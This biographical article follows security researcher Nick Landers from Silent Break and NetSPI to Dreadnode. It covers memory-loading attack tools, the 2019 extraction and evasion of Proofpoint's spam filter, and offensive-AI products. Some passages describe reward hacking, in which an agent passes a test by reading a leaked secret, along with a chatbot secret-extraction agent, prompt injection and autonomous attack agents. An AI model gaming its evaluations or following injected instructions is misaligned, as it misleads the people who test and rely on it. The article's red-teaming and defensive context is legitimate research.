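# Nick Landers: career from Silent Break Security to Dreadnode

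## Red-team tools and courses at Silent Break Security and NetSPI

Nick Landers is an American security researcher who builds tools for attacking computer systems and teaches others to build them. He was technical lead at Silent Break Security, a security testing firm in Utah, and became vice-president of research at NetSPI, the Minneapolis company that bought Silent Break in December 2020. He then co-founded Dreadnode, which uses AI for hacking and tests AI systems by attacking them.

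Landers was teaching courses on writing attack software by about 2016. In the summer of 2017, Silent Break released sRDI, a tool he later listed beside his name on a speaker slide. In 2019, he and Will Pearce, his future co-founder, attacked a commercial email filter made by Proofpoint. NetSPI still listed him as its vice-president of research at the end of March 2023. OODA Loop, a technology and security site, lists him after that as Dreadnode's co-founder and chief technology officer. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode, whose chief executive by then was Brad Palm (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing*).

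### Attacking with permission

Offensive security means finding weaknesses in computer systems by attacking them with the owner's permission, which separates it from crime. Criminals often use the same techniques, so people in the field argue about who should have them.

Clients usually buy either a penetration test or a red-team exercise. In a penetration test, the testers look for as many usable weaknesses as they can find in a defined target, such as a website or an internal network, in the time they have. A red team imitates a real attacker to test an organisation's defences. It picks a goal, such as the payroll database, and tries to reach it unnoticed. One weakness is enough if it leads to the goal, and the client learns whether its staff and monitoring would have caught a real intruder. The choice of tools therefore matters to a red team in a way it may not to a penetration tester,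 because an exercise that uses software every antivirus product already recognises tests little besides the antivirus product.

AI enters this work in two ways. AI red teaming is attacking an AI system, with permission, to find out how to make it fail or leak information, such as by getting a company's chatbot to reveal another customer's records. Offensive AI is using AI to carry out or speed up hacking tasks, such as having a language model work its way through a network that contains no AI. Most of what Landers published before Dreadnode was conventional work on Windows and Microsoft's cloud.

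### Silent Break, its sale, and Landers's titles

Silent Break tested networks and applications, ran red-team exercises and sold software for simulating attackers. NetSPI said it bought the company to add those services to its own business, which by its count already did more than 150,000 hours of penetration testing a year. It planned to build Silent Break's software into Resolve, its system for tracking weaknesses, so that customers could run automated red-team "plays" throughout the year. Silent Break's founder and chief executive, Brady Bloxham, became NetSPI's chief technology officer, and the team stayed in Lehi, Utah, and elsewhere in the United States. NetSPI also took over Silent Break's training programmes, which before the sale already covered malware development, adversary simulation and offensive machine learning. The announcement does not mention Landers, so it does not show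 whether he was involved in the machine-learning course.

Landers's job titles come from speaker biographies and press mentions. In 2019 the Las Vegas conference BSidesLV introduced him as Silent Break's technical lead, whose work ranged from consulting and red-team operations to writing malware. The training organisation SANS says he led the firm's red team in the same period. His titles changed quickly after the sale. In NetSPI's list of his press appearances, he is director of research in July 2021, head of adversarial research and development in August 2022, and vice-president of research in an article with predictions for 2023. Two other prediction articles for 2023 still give his title as director of research, so the date of his last promotion is uncertain by some months.

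### Dark Side Ops

Landers mainly taught a series of courses called Dark Side Ops, which he gave at Black Hat, a large annual security conference in Las Vegas, at other conferences and privately for companies. BSidesLV said in 2019 that he had "authored and presented" the series for more than three years, and his Black Hat biography of August 2022 uses the same wording with more than six. Both suggest that he started in 2016 or earlier. NetSPI says he founded the courses, which may well be right, but Silent Break described the 2019 malware course as a complete rebuild of an older one, "Custom Penetration Testing", and its description of the new version does not name the author of either.

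The malware course ran for two days in October 2019. According to Black Hat's *Dark Side Ops* (2019), a certificate of attendance that includes the course description, students received the source code of working attack tools, changed or added to it in every lab, and took the code home. They built the main parts of an intruder's toolkit: the program that first installs the attacker's software on a machine, the backdoor that regularly checks in with the attacker for orders, and the server that sends them. They also practised moving between workstations and getting past common defences.

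Silent Break argued for teaching this on the grounds that the industry had grown lazy about tools. Analysts kept publishing reports on the custom software of state-backed hackers, the firm said, while the testers who claimed to imitate those hackers bought "off the shelf" products that ran at the click of a button. A ready-made product hides the work that a break-in requires, so when it fails during an exercise, an operator who has never learned how such a tool works doesn't know what to do next.

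This argument comes from a firm selling a course. It is hard to dispute that people understand a tool better once they have built one. But the firm also claims that serious attackers write their own tools, so a good imitation of them must do the same, and later research on attackers' malware suggests this is only partly true.

### sRDI

Silent Break first handed out sRDI (Shellcode Reflective DLL Injection) at Black Hat in 2017, during the opening run of a second course, "Dark Side Ops II – Adversary Simulation". Soon afterwards, it put the whole project on GitHub with little explanation.

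A DLL, or dynamic-link library, is a Windows file of ready-made functions that programs load when they need them. For example, a program can open a network connection using code from a DLL instead of containing that code itself. To load a DLL, Windows reads the file from disk, lays its parts out in memory, connects it to any other libraries it depends on, and runs its start routine. Attackers came to like DLLs for the same reasons ordinary programmers did. They could write them in a language such as C instead of raw machine instructions, and they could get another running program to load them.

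Windows's own loading function accepts only libraries stored as files on disk, and antivirus companies learned to inspect those files. An attacker who loaded a library straight from memory would leave no file to inspect.

In 2009 the researcher Stephen Fewer published a way to do it. He wrote a rough copy of the Windows loader that a programmer could include in any DLL so that the library could load itself, which is why the method is called "reflective". Fewer's version ran only the library's start routine. In 2015 Dan Staples extended the loader so that it could then call a second function in the library and pass it data, which brought it closer to what Windows does for legitimate programs.

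The library still had to contain the loader, so anyone using the method needed the library's source code or tools that already supported the method. *sRDI*, a Silent Break post that NetSPI now hosts, explains how the developers removed this requirement. They rewrote the loader as shellcode, a self-contained block of machine instructions that can run anywhere in memory, and wrote a converter that joins it to an existing DLL. The DLL needs no preparation for reflective loading.

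The principle came from Fewer, the second function call from Staples, and the technique for turning C code into shellcode from a third researcher, Matt Graeber. The *sRDI* page on GitHub credits all three. Silent Break made the method work for nearly any library, where before it had worked only for specially built ones. The post uses "we" throughout, but the project is under Landers's account, monoxgas, and its page refers to "my code", so he was evidently its main author, or at least its maintainer.

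### Whether to publish attack tools

Silent Break kept sRDI private for almost two years before releasing it on GitHub, where criminals could download it as easily as red teams.

The debate over such releases is much older than sRDI. Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) summarizes both sides. Critics call publication irresponsible because it lets adversaries outsource their tool development. Supporters reply that public tools train new researchers and let defenders study a technique and try it on their own systems. The security researcher Paul Litvak expressed the criticism as a lost chance to make attackers spend resources writing their own tools. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, also observed that there was very little evidence for either view, and he set out to collect some. He built a program that compiled dozens of public attack libraries into every code pattern they could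 produce, then searched for those patterns in the security company Intezer's large malware database.

Intezer's *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* reports that many attackers take their memory-loading code from a small set of public libraries, and that Lazarus, Winnti, Trickbot, Ramsay and DarkHotel had all used Staples's 2015 library. MITRE's *Process Injection*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, also records reflective loading by Lazarus and another group, Leviathan. This is good evidence that real attackers use published loaders, but it concerns the library that sRDI grew out of, not sRDI itself.

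On 4 May 2022, the Russian security company Kaspersky announced in *A new take on “fileless” malware* that it had found a targeted campaign whose operators hid malicious code in Windows event logs. The full analysis, Securelist's *A new secret stash for “fileless” malware*, traces part of the attackers' software to Throwback, a backdoor that Silent Break had published. The encryption functions were the same, and some files kept the Throwback name. Other file names suggested a link to Slingshot, a commercial Silent Break product, but Kaspersky's analysts said they were unsure because they had no copy of the commercial tools to compare. They labelled the whole campaign "SilentBreak", after the tools they saw most.

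Kaspersky does not mention sRDI, but the hidden code it analyzed loads a library from memory, runs the library's start routine, finds a second function by a hash (a short numerical fingerprint) of its name, and passes that function some data. Silent Break's post lists the same steps in the same order. This resemblance is only a reason to suspect a link to sRDI, because Staples's loader could also call a second function and pass it data.

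The developers answered in the 2017 post that advanced hacking groups already had better ways of loading code into memory than the public ones, and that Silent Break's goal was to imitate real adversaries. Independent evidence supports the first point. DOUBLEPULSAR, a backdoor that a group known as the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017, could load a DLL from memory without the standard Windows function, and F-Secure's *DOUBLEPULSAR Usermode Analysis* found that it could do this with any DLL. At least one very capable attacker therefore had a general loader before sRDI was public.

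That is a good reason to build sRDI but a weaker reason to publish it, because a firm can imitate adversaries well with a private tool. Publication lets other red teams do the same and gives defenders a sample to study. It also helps less able attackers a lot, though the best gain little because they already have the technique. Litvak's results complicate the argument further, since on his evidence a red team that copies public code imitates Lazarus fairly well.

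Copying public code can also make attackers easier to detect. Litvak proposed writing detection rules from the code of public tools, arguing that code is harder to disguise than the text inside a program. In The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*, Intezer reported that it had found many almost undetected Lazarus tools by searching for users of MemoryModule, another public library for loading code from memory. Intezer could not have found them this way if Lazarus had used a privately written loader. Nobody in the 2020 debate had the data to show how far this offsets the help that public tools give weaker attackers.

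### Research at NetSPI

The same problem is easier to handle when a researcher finds a flaw in one company's product, because the company can fix it before anyone publishes. Landers's best-documented finding at NetSPI was a flaw of this kind, and the company fixed it before the finding was published.

It concerned Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Each Azure customer has a "tenant", an area that other customers should not be able to enter. Customers can automate tasks there with products that include the Power Platform, and they can install a gateway, a program on their own network that gives the cloud access to data there. Landers wanted to know whether somebody in the cloud could use a gateway to break into the network behind it. He found a worse problem, which was that a person running a false gateway could attack the Microsoft servers that connected to it.

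The weakness was in deserialization, the step in which a program rebuilds flattened data from another program into working objects. A sender who can choose which kinds of object the program builds may be able to choose one that runs commands. Microsoft's filter against this let through too many kinds. After getting past it, the NetSPI researchers gained full control of a Microsoft server and calculated that they could reach at least 1,300 secrets and certificates in about 180 vaults, where Azure stores passwords and keys. Some belonged to other customers. NetSPI reported the flaw to Microsoft in September 2022 and demonstrated it on a call in October. Microsoft fixed its public cloud in November and the remaining regions in December, with a rebuilt filter that accepts far fewer kinds of object.

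NetSPI made the finding public on 31 March, according to Zilberberg's *The Cross-Tenant Power Platform Connectors Vulnerability*, about three months after Microsoft's customers became safe from this particular attack. The technical account uses "we", but NetSPI's announcement names Landers alone as the discoverer. Microsoft could not have prepared a similar fix before sRDI was made public, because sRDI did not rely on a single mistake that Microsoft could correct.

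Landers gave his most prominent conference talk on conventional security in the same period. On 10 August 2022, he spoke for 40 minutes at Black Hat with James Forshaw of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown software flaws. The programme lists the talk as *Elevating Kerberos to the Next Level* (Forshaw and Landers, 2022), but the slides have "Taking" instead of "Elevating". Kerberos is the main system that computers on a company's Windows network use to verify who a user is. A central server issues encrypted tickets, and a machine that accepts a ticket reads the user's name and group memberships from it. Earlier researchers had mostly abused Kerberos to get from one machine to another, as Dark Reading's *Abusing Kerberos for Local Privilege Escalation* pointed out that week. Forshaw and Landers looked at how someone already logged on to a machine with ordinary rights could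 use Kerberos to become its administrator.

They found several ways to do it. In one, two parts of Windows examined different pieces of the same message, so the first approved a genuine ticket while the second acted on a forged one. Windows 11 already included a fix for that mistake, and the speakers went on to show other methods. *Taking Kerberos To The Next Level* (Forshaw and Landers, 2022) ends with settings that administrators can change and a log entry they can watch for. The slides do not credit either man with particular discoveries. The demonstrations used Forshaw's software.

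By early 2023, reporters were calling Landers about AI. According to NetSPI's list for those months, he commented on the risks of ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard and joined a SANS forum on AI. His own experience of attacking machine learning went back to the Proofpoint work of 2019.

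## The 2019 attack on Proofpoint's email filter

The email security company Proofpoint sells a product called Email Protection to organisations. It checks incoming messages before they reach the customer's mail server, and its MLX engine scores them for spam. In 2019 Landers and Will Pearce copied part of that scoring from outside, then used the copy to write emails that the real filter scored more favourably. They called the code Proof Pudding.

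The two men were colleagues at Silent Break, where Pearce was a senior consultant, led the firm's data operations and had taught Dark Side Ops for more than two years. In Decibel's *Dreadnode*, an undated interview with an investor in the company they later founded, they recalled that they had started to find machine-learning systems more often in the networks they broke into. They began some research projects to see what this meant for their work.

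Landers and Pearce (2019) presented the results in *42*, a 45-minute talk at the security conference DerbyCon on 7 September 2019. In the abstract, they promised mostly what is now called offensive AI: code that recognised when malware was running in a defender's test machine, code that worked out who controlled what in a Windows network, and an algorithm that learned to operate like a human intruder. The abstract does not mention Proofpoint, although the attack on its filter is the part of the talk that people remember.

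The code appeared on GitHub about two days later. *Proof-Pudding* (2019), Ecosyste.ms' index entry for the project, gives the owner as moohax, an account that Pearce (2022) listed as his own in *Machine Learning and the Optimization of Virtual Personae for Phishing, Mostly*. The project's introduction, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019), credits both men without separating their contributions, so it is unclear who wrote which part.

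### How they copied the filter

In model extraction, an attacker builds a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to many inputs, without seeing the original's code or training data. Dreadnode was still making tools for model extraction in 2026.

Proofpoint's filter leaked its scores through email headers, the technical lines at the top of a message that mail programs normally hide. It wrote several scores there so that customers could see how it had rated each message. An outsider shouldn't see these scores, because the filter adds them after the message leaves the sender. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an advisory named after the flaw's number in a public list, describes how they could get back to the sender. If someone writes to an address that doesn't exist at a customer's organisation, the filter scores the message and passes it on. The customer's mail server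 finds no such mailbox and returns a "bounce" message with the scores still in the headers.

According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Landers and Pearce sent many emails through the filter and recorded the scores each received. They checked how the scores correlated and chose to copy one named "mlxlogscore", which tracked the filter's ratings for spam and phishing. It generally ran from 1 to 999, and a higher number meant a safer message.

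An invented example shows why scores like these reveal so much. A filter starts every message at 500 points and adds or subtracts a fixed weight each time the word "garden", "refund" or "winner" appears. The attacker doesn't know the weights, but sends four messages and reads the scores.

| Words in the message | Score returned |
|---|---|
| none of the three | 500 |
| garden, refund | 550 |
| garden, winner | 400 |
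| refund, winner | 150 |

The unknown weights are g, r and w. The table gives g + r = 50, g + w = −100 and r + w = −350. Adding the three equations gives 2(g + r + w) = −400, so the weights sum to −200. Subtracting g + r from that sum leaves w = −250, and the same step for the other pairs gives r = −100 and g = 150, so four messages are enough to recover the whole model.

The attacker can now work out a message's score without sending it. A message that has to contain "winner" scores only 250, but adding "garden" twice raises it to 550, which is enough if the filter blocks everything under 500. If the filter had answered only "spam" or "not spam", the attacker would have learned from the same four messages that "winner" counts against a message, but not by how much, or how many times to add "garden" to make up for it.

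The real filter handled far more than three words, and nobody outside Proofpoint knew its formula, so Landers and Pearce could not solve equations as before. Instead, they trained a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers little by little until the program's predicted scores come close to the recorded ones. Landers and Pearce gave the network each email as a "bag of words", a list of the words in the email without their order.

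They then searched the finished copy for words that raised or lowered its score. In MITRE's account, "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" scored well, while "software", "99" and "unsub" scored badly. The low scores for "99" and "unsub" make sense, since bulk advertising is full of prices ending in 99 and unsubscribe links. "Tyson" is harder to explain. It may reflect a quirk of Proofpoint's training mail, and an attacker would probably not have guessed it without a copy to search.

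Words that fool the copy often fool the original too, because two models that learn the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Researchers call this transferability. Ecosyste.ms classes the project under adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such attacks. SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022) gives the usual reason for building a copy, which is that an attacker can inspect a local model freely and use methods that don't work on a hidden one. An attacker can instead test messages on the live filter, but a defender might notice any of those emails. Landers and Pearce tried the words they had found on the live filter, and according to MITRE, it gave their malicious emails better scores.

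### The CVE and the ATLAS entry

The flaw is listed as *CVE-2019-20634* on the CVE list, which MITRE runs to number publicly known security flaws so that companies can track and fix them. MITRE reserved the number and published the entry on 30 March 2020, more than six months after the talk. The entry covers Proofpoint Email Protection up to 8 September 2019.

Neither the CVE entry nor Proofpoint's advisory mentions a private warning before the talk. By contrast, NetSPI waited for Microsoft to fix the Azure flaw before announcing it. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that people who attacked machine-learning models normally published without notice, whereas most security researchers told the vendor first. Spring's team worked at CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of software flaws.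 In October 2020 they were still treating CVE numbers for machine-learning flaws as a thought experiment, though they noted one possible real case, a 2019 number for a weakness in Apple's Face ID.

The Proofpoint flaw has a severity score of 3.7 out of 10, or low. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a score of 4.3, or medium, on an older version of the scale. The 3.7 score reflects an attack that works over a network and needs no account but is difficult, and whose only recorded effect is a small loss of confidential information. The score therefore covers the leak of the filter's workings but not malicious emails getting through, although the description names that as the attacker's goal. If the scorer had also counted a small effect on the system's integrity, the scoring formula would have given 4.8, or medium.

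It isn't clear that the scale suits such flaws. When Spring and colleagues used it to score a general weakness in how most neural networks learn, they got 10.0, the maximum, and suspected that the scale was flawed.

MITRE added the attack to ATLAS as a case study on 23 October 2020, the day the catalogue began. It classes the case as an exercise, meaning researchers rather than criminals carried it out, and credits "Researchers at Silent Break Security" without naming them. AVID (2023), another catalogue of AI flaws, repeats MITRE's description almost word for word, so it isn't an independent source for what happened.

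### Proofpoint's reply

Proofpoint accepted that the attack was possible. Its advisory lists all versions of Email Protection as affected, and the codes beside the severity score mean that the report is confirmed, working attack code exists, and the available remedy is temporary. But the company disputed how much the attack would achieve against a real customer.

Proofpoint's most basic objection was that Landers and Pearce had copied the wrong score. The company said "mlxlogscore" was an interim score inside the engine that "is not used directly" to block spam. This contradicts MITRE's summary, in which a low overall score gets an email labelled as spam. Proofpoint's description is probably more accurate, since the company knows its own product. But an interim score can still be a good guide to the final one, and Landers and Pearce chose this score because it tracked the others, so the objection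 weakens but does not refute the claim that they beat the filter.

Proofpoint also said that MLX detects only spam, not viruses or malware. Targeted Attack Protection, a separate product, was unaffected, as were the company's other products. An attacker who attached malware would therefore still have had to get it past other checks. This is less reassuring for phishing, because a phishing message may contain no malware, only a request or a link to a fake login page. It is unclear how many such messages the other checks would have caught.

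The advisory also notes that Proofpoint updates its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy starts going out of date almost immediately. How quickly this happens depends on what changes, since new rules against current spam campaigns might not affect the general value of a word like "asset" for months. Neither side published measurements of this, and an attacker who could still collect scores could train a new copy.

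The strongest part of Proofpoint's reply concerns a second engine, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service, which updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Even a large batch of scores collected in advance is therefore little help in predicting how it will treat the next message to a particular person. Proofpoint said the "vast majority" of customers used it alongside MLX, but gave no figure. Landers and Pearce's results don't show that the attack worked on these customers. Testing that would have required sending matched pairs of emails, with and without the favourable words, through the full product and counting how many arrived.

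Finally, to stop the leak, Proofpoint recommended that customers turn on Recipient Verification, which rejects mail to nonexistent addresses before it reaches the customer's server, so that no bounce carries the scores out. Customers could also stop the filter from writing the scores into headers, an optional step that Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective. This step looks more thorough, because with Recipient Verification alone, someone who can read mail inside the organisation, such as an intruder with a stolen account, would still see the scores. MITRE recommends the same kind of defence against model extraction in general, including giving out fewer or less precise scores and limiting how many queries an outsider can make.

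The demonstration showed that Proofpoint's filter leaked enough information to train a useful copy, and that insights from the copy improved scores on the live system. It didn't show how often malicious emails that would otherwise have been blocked reached an inbox, and MITRE gives no success rate.

### Whether it was among the first

Landers and Pearce later told Decibel that the work "lacked any of the normal academic rigor, but it worked." That seems fair if "worked" refers to better scores rather than a measured delivery rate. By comparison, Kaspersky's researchers used a similar copy to attack one of their own malware detectors in 2021, then tested the altered files on the real detector and found that most got past it.

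In the same interview, they made the larger claim that Proof Pudding was "one of the first tangible examples" of such an attack defeating a widely used defensive product. They were selling AI security by then, so they had an interest in saying so. Their 2019 abstract also implied that research on attacking defenders' machine learning was easier to find than research on using machine learning for red teaming.

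Much of that earlier research did not involve a product on sale. Klein (2015), in *Defeating Machine Learning*, disguised attack code in different ways and tested it on a free antivirus program and a machine-learning model. Xu, Evans and Qi (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, an academic study at the University of Virginia, used an automated method to evade programs that detect malicious PDF files. Anderson (2017), in *Bot Vs Bot*, trained a program to alter malware until a detector passed it, but the detector was a model built for the demonstration, and he warns in his slides that any likeness to a vendor's model is incidental. Model extraction wasn't new either. SpecterOps traces its first formal treatment to a 2016 paper and suspects the idea is older.

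ATLAS contains earlier attacks on systems in use. In March 2016, users of the forum 4chan taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Tay didn't protect anything, so a closer case is a fraud that two people in China began in 2018. They fooled the facial recognition protecting a local government's tax system and collected $77 million.

The closest case is the attack on Cylance, an antivirus product that relied on machine learning. The security firm Skylight Cyber found that adding one particular string of text to a malicious file made Cylance treat it as harmless. MITRE dates this to 7 September 2019, the day of the DerbyCon talk, but the Skylight post it cites is from 18 July. Skylight had therefore publicly beaten a commercial machine-learning defence about seven weeks before Landers and Pearce spoke.

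"One of the first" is still accurate, since it doesn't mean the first, but a narrower claim is stronger. Proof Pudding is an early public case, perhaps the earliest, of someone copying a commercial security product's model and using the copy against the product. The next similar case in ATLAS dates from April 2020. Researchers at Berkeley copied online translation services and used the copies to make Google Translate produce errors. But ATLAS doesn't include every attack, and any criminals who copied a spam filter before 2019 would have had no reason to publish.

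Pearce went on to lead a red team at Microsoft and then joined NVIDIA as a machine-learning security researcher.

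## Dreadnode's founding, funding and products

Pearce and Landers founded Dreadnode, probably in 2023. The year comes from OODA Loop's company directory, which gives no source, and no incorporation record or securities filing has been found to confirm it. It is consistent with two other dates. NetSPI still listed Landers as a vice-president at the end of March 2023, and Ecosyste.ms dates the code repository for Rigging, Dreadnode's library for working with language models, to 29 January 2024.

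### Who ran it, and who had worked where

Undated entries in OODA Loop and CyberSecTools, another directory of security companies, list Pearce as chief executive and Landers as chief technology officer. Brad Palm was chief executive by November 2026, so both entries are out of date about Pearce and could be about Landers too. Landers may well have remained chief technology officer until CrowdStrike agreed to buy the company, but no dated source from 2026 confirms it.

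Palm is a Marine Corps veteran who has also led a red team. He and Pearce appeared on a podcast about companies in the Rocky Mountains, and Craig's episode notes, *Will Pearce & Brad Palm (Dreadnode)*, loosely call them "the founders". OODA Loop and Decibel name only Pearce and Landers as founders.

The best evidence of Landers's work at Dreadnode is his code. Exceeds AI, a service that automatically summarizes programmers' work, covers the changes made to Dreadnode's software development kit between February and October 2025 by monoxgas, the account that also holds sRDI. The account's owner wrote the foundations of the kit, then features for running and scoring agents, and in September a set of ready-made attacks on AI models. The summary doesn't name Landers, and because it is automatic, it can misjudge how much a change matters. Still, it suggests that he was writing the core of the product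 himself, not only managing others who did.

Pearce came to the company from NVIDIA, where he led the AI red team, according to SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems*. Craig says he also led one at Microsoft. Pearce told Decibel that NVIDIA "told us to go solve the hardest problem we could think of" and offered seemingly unlimited computing power. He said this widened his view of what AI could do for hacking, a view that had begun to change when the early GPT models came out.

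Pearce was answering for both founders in that interview, so a reader could take "us" to include Landers. Decibel's introduction strengthens that impression by crediting both men with having "built and augmented the AI red teams" of Microsoft, NVIDIA and many other large companies. OODA Loop repeats the phrase in its entry on Landers alone.

Landers's biographies don't support this. SANS's *Nick Landers*, which puts his NetSPI job in the past tense and so postdates it, lists only Silent Break and NetSPI as employers. NetSPI's *Nick Landers* and InfoconDB's *Nick Landers*, an entry in an archive of conference talks, don't mention Microsoft or NVIDIA either. SecurityWeek reports that Pearce came from NVIDIA and Landers from NetSPI. Decibel's word "augmented" might cover work that Landers did for Microsoft and NVIDIA as an outside consultant, in which case its sentence is misleading but not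 false. There is no good evidence that either company ever employed him.

### The $14 million round

Dreadnode raised $14 million in a Series A round. The investor database StartupIntros (2025) dates the announcement to February 2025. SecurityWeek names Decibel, Next Frontier Capital, In-Q-Tel, Sands Capital and Indie VC as investors. According to OODA Loop, Decibel led the round, and smaller backers included Aviso Ventures and Jon Oringer. The company said it would use the money to develop and sell two new products, Strikes and Spyglass.

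StartupIntros lists no other round. Databases like this often miss small early investments, so Dreadnode may have raised seed money without announcing it.

In-Q-Tel is a non-profit investment firm that the CIA helped set up in 1999 to bring commercial technology to American intelligence agencies. Its investment in Dreadnode suggests that someone in the intelligence community saw a use for the company's work, but doesn't show that any agency bought its products. Decibel and OODA Loop both say governments and leading AI developers are customers, but neither names any.

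Dreadnode's $14 million was small by the field's standards a year later. In March 2026 Armadin, which also builds AI attackers, announced $189.9 million in combined seed and Series A funding, more than 13 times as much. Cooley's *Armadin Secures $189.9 Million in Seed and Series A* (2026) calls it the largest such total in the history of cybersecurity. Cooley is Armadin's law firm, but the amount isn't in doubt. Armadin's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, had an advantage with investors because he had built the security company Mandiant, which FireEye bought for $1 billion. In-Q-Tel invested in both Armadin and Dreadnode. *Hadrian Raises $40 Million to Expand Autonomous Offensive Security Platform* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a third company, Hadrian of Amsterdam, raised $40 million in October 2026, bringing its total to $65 million.

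### Rigging

Rigging is free software for programmers who want to use a language model inside their own programs. Language models return loose text, which ordinary code handles badly. With Rigging, the programmer describes the form an answer should take, such as a list of machine names, and the library converts the model's text into that form. The programmer can also give the model tools to call, send it many requests at once, and switch to another company's model by changing a short piece of text. Dreadnode's *Rigging* states that the company's staff use the library daily.

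Nothing in that list is specific to hacking, but Rigging is useful to a security researcher because an agent needs all of it. In *Leveraging agents, crafting exploits, and mining the hidden gems of AI security*, Dawson used it to build a simple agent for a practice challenge in which a chatbot guards a secret. One language model writes a message to the chatbot. The program sends it, saves the reply, notes whether the approach seemed to help, and submits anything in the reply that looks like the secret for checking. If nothing does, the model tries again until it runs out of attempts. Dawson ran the agent with a very small free model, and it solved the challenge, which is one of the easier ones on Crucible.

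Landers may have written Rigging, which would fit his other work, but this is an unconfirmed guess. Dreadnode's page credits the company, Ecosyste.ms lists no authors, and Exceeds AI's record of the monoxgas account covers a different project.

### Strikes and Spyglass

The 2025 funding paid for two products, one for each of AI's two roles in offensive security. Strikes is for people building offensive AI, and Spyglass is for AI red teaming.

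Dreadnode describes Strikes as a platform for building, experimenting with and evaluating security agents. A user gives an agent tools, such as a program that finds which network services a machine is running, and limits the number of steps the agent may take. The user then writes a set of tasks, each with a target and a goal, and rules for scoring the results. Strikes runs the agent on several tasks at a time and logs every step. If the agent fails, the user can check the log to see whether it chose the wrong tool, misread an answer or stopped too early, then change the agent and run the same tasks again.

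Scoring needs care because an agent may pass a test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the task is to break into a server and retrieve a secret string, an agent could pass by reading a copy of the string left in a public log file. Its owner would then wrongly conclude that it can break into servers. According to its release notes (Dreadnode, 2026), the company responded in May 2026 by letting test writers combine a mechanical check, such as whether the string is right, with the judgement of a second language model. This should catch some cheating, although the second model can also make mistakes.

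Spyglass tests AI systems that an organisation already uses. A bank, for example, could regularly run attacks against its customer chatbot to learn whether an update had introduced a new vulnerability. Spyglass checks for weaknesses including prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text the model will read and the model follows them as if they came from its owner, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the data a model learns from.

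Dreadnode's development kit includes some of the attacks a tester would use. In one, a language model writes several attempts, another model grades the target's replies, and the program develops the attempts that came closest. The monoxgas account also added two attacks on programs that classify images. SimBA makes small changes to an image and keeps those that lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer, so it needs to see the classifier's scores. HopSkipJump needs only the final label but usually takes many more queries. Proofpoint's leaked scores were so valuable in 2019 because of this same difference between seeing scores and seeing only a label.

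### The 2026 platform

By mid-2026 Dreadnode offered a single platform for building, testing and deploying security agents. Craig's episode notes contrast this with start-ups that sell "AI-in-a-box". Their customers get a finished attacker and a list of findings. Dreadnode wanted customers to build their own agents and understand how they worked, which is close to what Silent Break told its students about writing their own tools.

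According to the platform's release notes from May to October 2026, customers could give an agent a package of skills for examining Android apps, or for working out what a compiled program does without its source code. From June an agent could keep notes on a project between runs, and from September customers could chain several steps into a "workflow". They could also run Anthropic's Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, inside the platform.

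Customers could already set a policy that stopped an agent before certain actions. In September, Dreadnode let a person see the exact action and the reason for the stop in the chat window, then approve or reject the action. It also made the software easier to install on networks with no internet connection, which military and intelligence customers often need. The company can't see what those customers do with the software on such networks.

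On 23 July Dreadnode released tools for attacking older kinds of machine learning, such as fraud detectors and spam filters. They cover model extraction and three other types of attack. Evasion alters an input so that the model classifies it wrongly. Membership inference is used to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. Model inversion is an attempt to reconstruct what the training data looked like.

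In 2019, Landers and Pearce used their own code to extract and then evade Proofpoint's filter. Nearly seven years later, their company's customers could start from five worked examples and a guide, and from September they could practise on public targets that included a fraud-detection model. These resources make it much easier for a bank to test its own fraud detector, though they would also make it easier for a fraudster who could get an account to attack one.

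### The case for building offensive AI

Pearce made the case for such tools on behalf of both founders in the Decibel interview, which appeared on an investor's website. Landers has spoken about AI under his own name at least twice, at the SANS forum in 2023 and in Robust Intelligence's *AI Security Interview Series*, where he was interviewed by Hyrum Anderson, who trained a program to disguise malware in 2017. The organisers describe both appearances as discussions of risks and of how to defend AI systems, and neither description includes his opinion on whether people should build AI that attacks.

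Pearce began by saying that technology is often dual use, meaning it can serve good or bad ends. His example was the Windows API, the functions programs use to interact with Windows, which people have used to write both hospital software and ransomware. The comparison works well for Rigging, which a hospital could also use. It works less well for an agent that breaks into networks, because breaking in is all the agent does, and whether that is good or bad depends only on the owner's permission.

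He also argued that if Dreadnode didn't push AI's ability to attack, "someone else will—and probably not with good intentions." That prediction has held up, but it doesn't settle what Dreadnode should do, because another capable tool can still make matters worse if it spreads.

His main argument was that "offense drives defense". Understanding an attack sooner helps defenders detect it and respond faster. A company that runs an AI attacker against its own network can find weaknesses and fix them before a criminal exploits them. Large companies now build products on this idea. In September 2026 CrowdStrike and NVIDIA announced SafeMind, which pairs an attacking model with a defending one so that each round of attacks improves the defences, according to Mboizi (2026), in *CrowdStrike, NVIDIA Launch Dual-Use Cybersecurity AI*. CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode two months later.

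### What criminals did with similar tools

The main objection is that offensive AI lowers the cost of an attack as soon as it is available, while defenders need months or years to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. This was mostly a worry about the future in 2025, but a free tool called ARTEX made it concrete in 2026.

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised testing. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains how it works. The operator gives it a target and an objective, and has little to do after that. One agent splits the objective into tasks, other agents carry them out with common security tools, and all of them add what they learn to a shared record. Within weeks, criminals and groups with links to China were using ARTEX for real break-ins.

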